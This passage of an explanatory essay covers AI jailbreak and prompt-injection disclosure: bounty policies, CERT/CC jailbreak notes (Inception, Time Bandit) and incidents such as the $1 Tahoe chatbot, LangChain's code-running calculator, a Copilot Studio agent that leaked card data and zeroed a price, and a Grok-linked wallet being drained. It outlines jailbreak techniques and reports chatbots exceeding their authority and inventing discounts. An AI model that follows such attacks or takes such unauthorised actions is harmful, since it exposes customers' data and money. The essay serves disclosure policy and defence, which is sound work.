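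According to the forum post, OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The post's preferred explanation is that the systems were already fairly robust, but low awareness and reluctance to pay are other possible explanations it gives. Outsiders cannot tell which is right, because OpenAI does not publish the reports it accepts and rejects.

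Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a programme called 0DIN that pays for flaws found in other companies' models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for a "guardrail jailbreak" and $15,000 for extracting a model's learned parameters. The programme excludes illegal substances for the main Claude models and several others, so getting a drug recipe out of one of those models would earn nothing.

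Jailbreak reports can be worth buying even when the buyer cannot fix the model. Mozilla's 0DIN cannot retrain another company's model, but it turns confirmed findings into tests and attack data for its commercial services, according to CyberSecTools' *0DIN AI Bug Bounty*, an entry in a directory of security products. Businesses that build on somebody else's model can use these to find out what might get through and add their own protection.

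In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and listed a paid bounty for universal jailbreaks only at Anthropic. Google excluded jailbreaks, Meta limited its programme to privacy and security issues, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no such bounty. A year later, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the Grok and Gemini models it tested, but none in the Claude and GPT models. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered bounties for universal jailbreaks. This does not show that bounties caused the difference, since a company with strong defences can offer them without expecting to pay out often.

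### What 264 vendors' policies cover

Piao and colleagues studied how typical these rules are. They took 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine categories of AI product. They then searched bounty platforms, the companies' websites and the wider web for instructions on reporting vulnerabilities. They found 168 policy documents, 48 of which mentioned AI. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 100 AI-related passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.816). One of them then labelled the rest.

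The researchers sorted the companies into three groups:

- **Proactive** (46 companies, 17%): they specify which AI flaws they want to hear about, or at least offer a separate channel for them. Only nine, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, actively encourage such reports and explain in detail how they assess them.
- **Silent** (115 companies, 44%): they accept vulnerability reports but have not updated their policies to address AI. Some may still act on an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched a prompt injection that its policy did not mention.
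- **Restrictive** (103 companies, 39%): 96 of them have no reporting channel that the researchers could find, and seven explicitly refuse AI reports.

Nearly all members of the restrictive group offer no way to report any flaw, so the group's size is weak evidence of attitudes to jailbreaks. The policies that name particular AI flaws are better evidence.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that refuse it |
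|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues observe that companies most readily accept AI flaws that they describe in traditional security terms, such as access to data. But only 11 policies mention jailbreaks, so the often-repeated acceptance rate of 27% represents three companies. The data end in August 2025, before Google's separate AI programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty began.

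The researchers used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, to check whether the policies match what goes wrong in practice. About 320 of its incidents up to 2024 involved companies in the study. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these, misinformation 15%, and breaches of privacy 11%. The technical security and robustness problems that most policies cover made up 29%. The harms the public hears about most are therefore often ones that companies do not treat as reportable flaws.

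This mismatch is weaker evidence for jailbreak bounties than it may seem. A chatbot can give a false or racist answer to an ordinary question, and paying people to find jailbreaks would do little to prevent that. The database also relies heavily on news reports, so it probably over-represents harms that attract attention and misses attacks that companies quietly fix. Piao and colleagues caution that this comparison is less precise than the rest of their study.

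### The arguments for excluding jailbreaks

The policies in the study give several reasons for refusing reports of AI flaws. Eight cite a lack of demonstrated impact, seven say the behaviour is expected, five mention results that nobody can reproduce consistently, and four class the flaws as an accepted low risk. Only two say a patch is impossible. OpenAI made that argument well known, but few other companies seem to use it.

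#### No discrete fix

OpenAI is right that an individual jailbreak prompt can't be fixed like an ordinary software bug. An engineer can often find the faulty line of code behind a bug, correct it and check that the attack no longer works. A model has no such line to correct, and when OpenAI blocked one DAN prompt, users reworded it.

A company can pay for reports of problems that have no discrete fix, and Google has done so for years. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes to fix, from abuse risks, which often come with a useful feature and require protection against large-scale exploitation. Google offered up to $13,337 for reports of abuse risks. A way to flood Google Maps with fake reviews undetected would qualify, but a report that one restaurant has fake reviews would not. Google could likewise accept reports of universal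 jailbreaks and refuse reports of single bad answers.

Through its bug bounty programme, Anthropic wants to find jailbreaks, continuously measure how well its safeguards work, and test whether its monitoring detects attacks. A successful jailbreak helps with the last two aims even if nobody can rule out another one. Classifiers also make the problem more like an ordinary engineering task, because a company can retrain a classifier on a new attack without retraining the underlying model.

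Some evidence suggests that defences improve under this kind of pressure. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, interviewed Matt Fredrikson, whose company, Gray Swan, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its first public contest, in September 2024, participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day, and the weakest within minutes. Fredrikson said that AI companies had since made their models substantially more robust. He is talking about his own customers, but government and independent testers have also reported that jailbreaks take longer to find.

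Piao and colleagues call it worrying that providers who say they cannot directly fix these weaknesses are selling products they know will remain vulnerable. The researchers compare this with the early software industry, which shipped products first and repaired them later, leaving customers with the risk. On this view, the lack of a fix is a reason for a provider to limit what its model can do or who can use it, but not a reason to stop collecting reports.

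#### Results that vary

Google said its staff struggle to verify reported prompts because a model's replies vary. When a prompt fails, they cannot tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the prompt works about once in a hundred attempts. Small differences between related models, or a change in training, can also make a problem disappear and come back.

This is a real cost for the people who check reports, but it does not make the flaw less serious. If a prompt succeeds with probability p at each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

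1 − (1 − p)^n

A jailbreak prompt that is too unreliable for a reviewer to reproduce may still be reliable enough for an attacker who makes repeated attempts with a script. If a prompt works 1% of the time, a reviewer who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it work, while an attacker who tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker still has to recognise a correct answer, and a provider that monitors accounts may ban him long before the 300th attempt.

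A bounty can require a success rate instead of a single demonstration. OpenAI does so for third-party prompt injection, which must work at least 50% of the time. The forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that this is far too high, since a terrorist group would need only one success to get help with a weapon. The objection is sound for weapons, but OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% rule to the hijacking of agents, where an attacker often has to succeed against a stranger on the first attempt. For jailbreaks, a sensible threshold would depend on how many attempts a user can make before the provider notices.

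Better records would help with the rest. Google prefers its in-product feedback because it captures the model version and context, which are much of the information its reviewers lacked. Google could collect the same information and still pay for the reports that prove important.

#### No third party harmed

Google's point about the user's own session is strongest for jailbreaks like OpenAI's example, in which a user gets a chatbot to swear at them. The user asked for the result, and nobody else has to see it. Piao and colleagues compare this to a spell-checker correcting an abusive letter, which nobody could report as a bug. But spell-checker makers, unlike chatbot makers, don't claim to prevent abusive text.

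The argument fails when the answer can be used to harm people outside the session. A person who obtains instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous is the only one in the conversation, but other people would fall ill. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently accept this, since the harm from the jailbreaks they pay for would occur entirely outside the chat. Google's rule against rewarding harm that is already possible with other tools is a better way to separate trivial jailbreaks from serious ones, because it depends on what the user can newly do. However, Google also excludes all jailbreaks, so one that provided something new would still earn nothing.

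A company may still find the harm difficult to verify. A researcher can prove that a prompt injection changed a test account by showing the account before and after, but cannot prove in a bug report that a chatbot's answers would help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic instead grades the answers for accuracy and detail, which requires experts and works only for the subjects they have prepared.

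#### An endless supply

The total a company pays in jailbreak bounties depends on how many jailbreaks people find, and even if infinitely many exist, they could be very hard to find. Still, the possibility of infinitely many jailbreaks is a good argument against paying a fixed sum for every prompt that works, because a company that paid for each one would run out of money or patience.

Existing programmes limit their payouts in several ways. Anthropic pays only for new universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's first GPT-5.5 programme reserved its full reward for the first person to succeed. 0DIN pays little and excludes some subjects. Gray Swan's contests have a fixed prize fund, so sponsors know the total cost in advance. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 for a contest on prompt injection against agents. Google DeepMind helped fund it even though prompt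 injections, like jailbreaks, come in endless variations.

Duplicate reports are harder to handle, because two prompts with no words in common can exploit the same weakness, and two that look alike can work for different reasons. Google already had a rule for similar cases in its abuse programme, where a panel could decide that several closely related reports deserved only one reward. Applying it to jailbreaks would take more judgement and probably cause more disputes. This administrative difficulty seems to be the best remaining argument for keeping ordinary jailbreaks out of a public bounty.

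### Does exclusion mean that a jailbreak is not a security problem?

A jailbreak may be a real flaw even if a company's bug bounty excludes it, because bounty rules set which reports the company will pay for. Google, for instance, does not pay for flaws it already knows about, though those flaws can still cause harm. OpenAI wrote only that safety issues "do not fit well" in a bug bounty, and it asked people to report them elsewhere. Google conceded that jailbreaks cause harm.

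A reward does not prove that a jailbreak is a security vulnerability. OpenAI created its Safety Bug Bounty partly for problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has a separate reporting channel for conventional flaws such as misconfigured servers. Both companies treat universal jailbreaks as a safety matter but pay for them much as they would for a serious vulnerability.

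The payments count against the idea that jailbreaks are only the user's responsibility. A company that offers $50,000 for a way past its biology safeguards is treating any such bypass as a defect in its own product, even though a user would have to type the prompt. The payments don't show that companies see a prompt that makes ChatGPT swear in the same way. Jailbreaks that help with fraud or ordinary malware fall between these extremes. Researchers can usually report them to the provider, but there is no standing offer of payment.

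The private programmes can also keep findings from people outside them. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has resolved it. If the same technique works on another provider's model, the person who found it needs Anthropic's permission to warn that provider.

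## Two jailbreaks in a public vulnerability database

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models can report it to a coordinator independent of those companies. The best-known coordinator in the United States is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988 it has taken reports of software vulnerabilities, arranged fixes with vendors and published advisories once the fixes were out. Its staff wrote a handbook on the practice, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsors CERT/CC's public database of vulnerability notes.

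On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC added note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), to its public vulnerability database. The note describes two techniques that worked on most of the leading chatbots. CERT/CC could list them because its definition of a vulnerability is broad. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) quotes that definition, which contains only the second half of the CVE Program's definition, so a violation of a security policy is enough to count as a vulnerability.

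### What the two jailbreaks had in common

David Kuszmar reported the first jailbreak and named it "Inception". The user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. Jacob Liddle reported the second jailbreak, in which the user asks the model how it should *not* answer a request and then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. Both give the model a task that sounds legitimate, such as telling a story or explaining a mistake, and a good answer to that task includes the forbidden text. This looks like another case of what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives.

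CERT/CC listed eight products as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second jailbreak affected all of these except Meta AI. Nearly identical wording worked on each product, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness in popular AI systems.

CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought their reach across chatbots increased the risk of someone using them to produce phishing emails, malware or instructions for making weapons. That reach matters mainly because an attacker can use the same prompt on another chatbot when one company fixes theirs.

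### How the companies replied

CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, 50 days before publication. It notified Meta on 18 March and X, for Grok, on 8 April, 17 days before publication. Microsoft is not among the notified companies, although its Copilot is listed as an affected product.

The note includes only one company statement, from DeepSeek. The report had apparently included an example of the model revealing its "internal parameters" and "system prompt". DeepSeek replied on 27 March that the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

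The first part of this reply is a good argument, because language models readily invent plausible details about themselves. If these details were invented, the report loses the part that most resembles a conventional security flaw. CERT/CC did not publish the example, so outsiders cannot check whether they were.

The second part depends on the definition of a vulnerability. DeepSeek explained a jailbreak as a way of "bypassing security restrictions through specific contexts", which is very close to CERT/CC's own definition. It is also unclear why the weakness should not be architectural, since a bug peculiar to DeepSeek's software would not make seven other products fail in response to the same words. The cause is more likely to be in how all these companies build and train chat models. But DeepSeek did not blame users or deny that it had work to do. It disagreed with CERT/CC more about how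 to classify the problem than about who should deal with it.

For each of the other six companies, the note has the line "We have not received a statement from the vendor". However, CERT/CC also wrote in the same note that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. In an earlier CERT/CC note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), the same line appears for OpenAI below a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson. The line probably means that the company left one field of the record empty, not that it ignored the report. Readers of VU#667211 therefore cannot tell which companies replied or what they changed.

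### What a listing establishes

That earlier note, from January 2025, concerned another of Kuszmar's jailbreaks, "Time Bandit", in which the user set the conversation in a past era and gradually moved to forbidden subjects. The note fits the usual form of a vulnerability report much better, because it names one vendor and one model, and CERT/CC's staff reproduced the problem themselves. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed their prompt, told them that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. One of OpenAI's safeguards had detected the request but had not stopped another part of the service from responding, which is the sort of fault an engineer can find and correct. According to CERT/CC, OpenAI has mitigated the problem.

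VU#667211 shows only that a coordinator found two reports credible enough to send to seven companies and publish. In the note, CERT/CC does not describe any tests of its own, name the affected model versions, or give a success rate. The note has no CVE number or severity score. It is also inconsistent about DeepSeek, which appears among the products affected by Inception in the description but as "Not Affected" in the vendor list. The format may partly explain this. In the machine-readable version of its notes, CERT/CC supports only the statuses "affected" and "not affected" and refers readers to the vendors' statements for anything more, so a status cannot show that a company accepts the facts but disputes the classification.

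CERT/CC has coordinated fixes among several vendors for decades, so the number of vendors a jailbreak affects only partly explains why it fits badly into this system. When a shared software library has a flaw, its maintainers correct the code once, each vendor releases an update, and customers check their version number to see whether they are safe. The products affected by Inception have no shared component that somebody could correct, so each company has to retrain its own model or adjust its own classifiers. Customers of a hosted chatbot have no update to install and often cannot tell whether the model has changed. Providers of downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama, cannot correct the copies already on other people's computers.

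Researchers at CERT/CC had anticipated the difficulty. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* what would happen if flaws in machine-learning systems received CVE numbers. They could answer some of the questions this raised but thought that others might require a new approach to managing vulnerabilities. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) likewise argue in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that flaws in machine-learning models differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need a specialised process.

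A listing also goes out of date without anyone noticing. CERT/CC last revised VU#667211 four days after publication, and the listing doesn't show whether either jailbreak still works today. Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which has a commercial interest in the subject, addresses this gap by retesting its private catalogue of jailbreaks on new models. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that the number that worked fell from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Claude Opus 4.8. It also reports 11 on Claude Fable 5, but that figure is not comparable because the model's suspension cut the testing short.

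### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

Kuszmar contacted OpenAI before CERT/CC published Time Bandit. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, which cites the news site BleepingComputer, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, where its bounty programme excluded jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that such experiences were still typical. Both have a stake in the matter, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the companies concerned, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the address xAI (now SpaceXAI) gives for model issues to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots that included redacted instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. They also tried Google's in-product feedback, which gave them no confirmation and let them report a single bad answer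 but not describe a technique.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have two main complaints about the companies that do accept reports. First, OpenAI's and Anthropic's non-disclosure agreements have no time limit, whereas conventional coordinated disclosure asks the finder to stay silent for only a few months and lets them tell other affected vendors in the meantime. Second, each company grades the severity of reports against criteria it does not publish, even though a low grade spares it embarrassment.

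They also suspect that some companies ignore reports for fear of being sued. Legal scholars have warned that a company's own records of a risk might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. This may partly explain why companies don't respond, but ignoring reports would be a poor legal strategy, because the researcher keeps a copy of his email, and a company that was warned and did nothing may look worse in court than one that tried to fix the problem.

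In the near term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept reports on many kinds of harm year-round, publish their grading criteria, and share data on jailbreaks with one another. Companies could still keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and could inform governments and other affected companies. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who is submitting, grade each report with outside experts, notify all affected companies at the same time, pay rewards from a fund the companies provide, and publish how long each company took to fix its models.

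The clearinghouse would remove the most obvious weakness of VU#667211, which is that nobody outside the companies knows what they did. But it would also collect the most dangerous working prompts in one place, so a thief would need to break into only one organisation. And it could notify a company but not make it act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that even FAR.AI, which has contacts at the companies, has no guarantee that they will act on a finding.

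Some of this already exists. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Its programme for biological and other weapons remains closed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. Another possible reason is that publishing a technique for extracting information about pathogens could do harm that no later fix would undo, whereas defenders can often patch the software that a cyberattack targets.

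In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to several recipients, including CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, specialists at the Software Engineering Institute review each report they receive and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Researchers therefore have somewhere to report flaws, but the outcome still depends on the companies' cooperation.

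#### Kimi

The British security firm Mindgard followed the conventional procedure fairly closely when it reported a jailbreak of the Kimi models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to discuss forbidden subjects, including biological weapons and assassinations. Once jailbroken, the models also suggested further harmful topics on their own. Mindgard informed Moonshot at the end of July 2026, and a description of the vulnerability appeared in September, without the key details needed to repeat the attack.

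Moonshot told the BBC that it was analysing the findings and talking to the researchers. It said that Kimi generally refused a high proportion of such requests in its internal tests. That may well be true, but it does not address Mindgard's finding, which concerned requests made after a jailbreak.

Mindgard did not establish whether Kimi's answers about biological weapons would have helped anyone make one. It argued that the safeguards should have prevented the conversation whether or not the answers were useful. The conversation shows that a safeguard failed, but not how dangerous the failure was. Mindgard also claimed that a jailbroken K2.6 could potentially run code and connect to the internet. That would be closer to a conventional security problem, because an attacker could then use Moonshot's computers against someone else.

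#### A report marked "resolved"

Whether a fix lasts is harder to establish. In December 2026, the Greek news site iGuRu.gr reported a researcher's complaint that Anthropic had not answered his messages about a jailbreak the company had described as resolved. The researcher is apparently Kuszmar, since the jailbreak is Inception and the article refers to a July account of his work. In that account, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, Kuszmar (2026) described several techniques that worked on nearly all the major models and called for companies to slow down deployment. According to iGuRu.gr, there were seven techniques, and two worked on Claude. The researcher retried Inception on Claude a few days before Anthropic's stock-market flotation and found that exactly the same prompts still worked.

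If he is right, this is hard to excuse. CERT/CC had told Anthropic about Inception 21 months earlier, and blocking an exact copy of a known prompt is about the easiest task a provider faces. But the claim rests on his own account, and how much it matters depends on what Claude told him. "Resolved" may have been accurate when Anthropic wrote it, if a later version of Claude lost the protection. Either way, a company that closes a jailbreak report needs to keep the prompt and try it on each new model, as software engineers rerun old tests to check that a bug has not returned.

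### Legal risk for people who test models

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers may not feel safe reporting a jailbreak. Asking a model for forbidden answers breaks the provider's usage policy, even if the researcher wants to help. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who report security flaws in good faith, but the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its security programme. OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules were an exception, because their safe harbour covered jailbreak research.

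In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets write that their company, which runs bug bounties for other businesses, has long advocated stronger legal protections for independent researchers. The workshop behind CSET's *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, which brought together security specialists, AI researchers and lawyers, also had legal issues on its agenda.

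A provider can promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts. The promise about accounts matters more in practice, because closing an account ends the research immediately and does not require a court. But a provider cannot promise that prosecutors, or third parties harmed by the research, will not take legal action.

A researcher and a criminal may type the same prompt, and the provider can often tell them apart only by what they do next. It therefore makes sense to protect people on condition that they stop once they have shown the problem, report it privately and do not pass on the dangerous text. If applied without exceptions, the view that whoever types a jailbreak is responsible for it would make offenders of the people who tell providers that their safeguards have failed.

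## When a business gives a chatbot the power to act

The DAN prompts got ChatGPT to write things that OpenAI did not want it to write. When a business connects a model to its refund system, customer records or servers, a similar prompt can get the model to move money, expose someone else's details or run code. The provider trained the model and the user typed the prompt, but the business decided what the model could access, and it could often have given the model less access.

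### Chatbots that could only make promises

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, found that its sales chatbot would talk about more than cars. The chatbot ran on ChatGPT and came from Fullpath, which sells software to dealers. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* describes screenshots in which the chatbot wrote Python code for the equations of fluid flow and appeared to recommend a Ford truck. According to VentureBeat, a developer, Chris Bakke, then told it to end every reply by calling the reply a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. He offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which normally started at $58,195. The chatbot's reply began "That's a deal" and ended "no takesies backsies", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 622*.

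Futurism reported that the offer was not legally binding, and contract law generally does not let buyers enforce an offer they know is a mistake. The chatbot could look up information about the dealership, but there is no sign that it could draw up a contract or take a payment. Bakke had broken no obvious OpenAI rule, since OpenAI lets ChatGPT write code and discuss cheap cars. He had got around Fullpath's instruction that the chatbot stick to car sales, which is a prompt injection in Willison's terms.

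Fullpath gave two accounts of that weekend. In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, the company said that it had stopped all of the more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chatbot, and that the chatbot had never shared a dealership's data. Its chief executive, Horwitz (2023), then wrote in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* that hundreds of hacking attempts had all failed, as had 99% of 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things, which means about 30 succeeded. These are the company's own figures, but it makes sense to count the two kinds of attempt separately. A poem on a car dealer's website embarrasses the dealer, while a leak of customers' details would have harmed people who had nothing to do with the prank.

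A chatbot's promises can still cost a business money. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for what its website's chatbot had told a passenger. In June 2026, a BMW dealer in Toronto withdrew an offer to buy back a customer's car because its chatbot had set the price too high. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the dealer honoured the offer after journalists contacted it and now lets only people present offers. Neither customer had manipulated the chatbot, so both were in a much better position than Bakke.

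A British case from February 2026 falls somewhere in between. A shop owner wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked his website's chatbot into a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80%, and placed an order worth more than £8,000. When the owner cancelled the order, the customer threatened to take him to the small claims court, according to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*. The Hong Kong news site Sing Tao Headline's *AI客服传「自作主张」生成两折优惠 英国小店取消订单 恐陷入法律纠纷* (2026) adds that the conversation lasted an hour. The customer said he was testing the chatbot's arithmetic, praised its answers, and moved on to discounts for a "hypothetical" order. The chatbot then made up a discount code that was not in the shop's system.

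The owner's post is the only source for the story, and the two reports do not explain how anyone could pay with a code that the shop's system did not contain. The owner said that his company required a person to approve every discount and that the chatbot had no authority over money. If the checkout accepted the reduced price, no software enforced the company's rule. If the checkout rejected the code and the customer claimed the discount afterwards, the shop's limits worked and the dispute was only about the chatbot's promise.

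### A calculator that ran any code

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models. Because models make mistakes in arithmetic, early versions included a component called LLMMathChain, which had a model turn the user's question into Python code and then ran the code to get the answer. *CVE-2023-29374*, an entry in the security company Wiz's database, explains that LLMMathChain used Python's exec function, which runs whatever code it receives. A user could therefore ask for code that did something other than arithmetic, and if the model wrote it, the application would run it. That code might read private files, copy the passwords that the application used for other services, or delete data.

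In April 2023 this flaw received a CVE number. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the official record, describes it as prompt injection in LangChain up to version 0.0.131 that can execute arbitrary code, and does not mention any model. It gives the vendor and product only as "n/a", but INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists LangChain as the vulnerable product. INCIBE's entry gives the flaw 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the common scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. The score is so high because, according to the scoring details that Wiz reproduces, an attacker could work over a network with little difficulty and needed neither an account nor any action by another person.

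It was right to file the flaw against LangChain. The component prompted the model for Python, and the model supplied it. Almost any model that can program could have produced the malicious code, and training a model to refuse requests for code would make it useless to programmers. A cautious model might have refused the most suspicious requests, but a calculator that accepted only numbers and arithmetic signs would have removed the danger altogether. The flaw also fits the public catalogue much better than the Inception jailbreak fits CERT/CC's database, because developers could check whether their version of LangChain was affected.

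ChatGPT also runs code written by its model, but in a sandbox, and OpenAI's bounty rules do not treat running code there as a flaw. The same behaviour can therefore be a critical vulnerability in one product and an advertised feature in another. The score of 9.8 applies to the component in general, and a developer who had run it on an isolated machine with no private data would have risked much less.

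### A booking agent with too many permissions

The security company Tenable tested a more typical business agent in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025). Its researchers built the agent with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents without writing code. The agent could create, look up and change travel bookings, and answer questions about extras such as a spa day. The researchers connected it to a file of invented customers and card numbers, and gave it restrictive instructions.

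The agent did not list its tools when the researchers asked directly, but it did when they reworded the request to look like part of its instructions. They then asked for bookings 23 to 25 and received the card details of all three customers. Finally, they got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. Customers needed permission to edit a booking so they could change their dates or number of guests, but that permission covered every field in the record, including the price.

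The researchers got the card details without any trick. They had given the agent a tool that fetched one booking by its number, and the agent used it three times. The more basic fault was that nothing checked whether the person asking had made the booking. Web developers have long known about this mistake. An online shop makes it if it shows an order to anyone who types the order number into the address bar. Even a model immune to jailbreaks would have given out the card details, perhaps one customer at a time.

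Tenable built the agent it attacked, so the test shows what a careless builder could do with Copilot Studio, but not how many real agents have the same faults. Tenable reported no success rates, and it sells a service for securing AI systems. But the faults are believable, because someone in a hurry could easily grant permission to edit a whole booking without considering that this includes the price.

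### Instagram accounts and a crypto wallet

Real attackers exploited the same kind of weakness in 2026. In March, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could resolve account problems, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. By the end of May, instructions for abusing it were circulating on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker started a password reset for someone else's Instagram account and told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker choose a new password. Hackers briefly defaced the Obama White House's old account and claimed to have taken short account names worth more than half a million dollars in total.

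Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports a vulnerability in an "AI-assisted account recovery system" for Instagram. The company's filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April, 44 days before Meta discovered it. The Decoder reports that Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the reset links and made the affected users choose new passwords.

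Meta disputed the many news reports that hackers had tricked its chatbot. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, it wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in separate code had left the system without a proper check that the email address belonged to the account. Meta may well prefer to admit to an ordinary bug than to an assistant that could be tricked, but its explanation fits the video, in which the attacker used no persona and simply asked. Under either explanation, conventional software should have made that check, whatever the assistant wrote. The hackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent by text message. If so, a fixed check outside the model stopped the attack after the assistant had let it through.

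The other incident involved xAI's chatbot, Grok, and Bankr, a service whose bot carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in posts on X. Bankr had created a wallet tied to Grok's X account. In May 2026, an attacker posted an encoded message, which Grok translated into plain English in a public reply. The translation contained an instruction to Bankr's bot, and the bot carried it out. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that about 80% of the money had been returned.

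*Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* places the danger at the point where Bankr's bot treated Grok's public text as a command, though CryptoSlate could not examine the original message because it had been deleted. That seems right. Translating a message is a normal request for a chatbot, and xAI could hardly train Grok to refuse it. Bankr's system acted as if Grok's posts were orders from the wallet's owner, although anyone on X could influence what Grok posted. The attacker had reportedly also unlocked the wallet's transfer tools by sending it a digital token as a gift, so an outsider could increase the wallet's powers.

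### The argument that deployers are responsible

David C regards a language model as a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority, and thinks this weakness can't be fully fixed. He therefore advises designers to assume that a successful attacker can do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. On that assumption, the most important protections are fixed rules outside the model that limit its actions. A business should treat requests from its own chatbot much as it treats a form filled in by an unknown visitor to its website.

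Suppose the furniture shop lets its assistant handle refunds. The model should only be able to submit a request with an order number and an amount, which ordinary code checks before sending any money. The code takes the shopper's identity from his login, not from what he types in the chat. It confirms that he placed the order, that the shop has received the returned item and hasn't already refunded it, and that the amount is no more than he paid. If a shopper persuades the model to play a manager who has no rules and grants him $2,000 for a $90 table, the code will reject the request because the amount is more than he paid.

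Security engineers call the underlying principle least privilege, which means each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its task. For the four systems that had some power to act, this suggests fairly simple limits.

| System | What the model's output could do | A limit that would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's calculator | Run any Python code | Accept only arithmetic |
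| Tenable's booking agent | Read any booking and edit every field | Open only the logged-in customer's booking, with the price locked |
| Instagram's support assistant | Have a reset code sent to a new email address | Require proof that the person already controls the account |
| Bankr's wallet for Grok | Transfer tokens | Ignore commands in public posts that strangers can influence |

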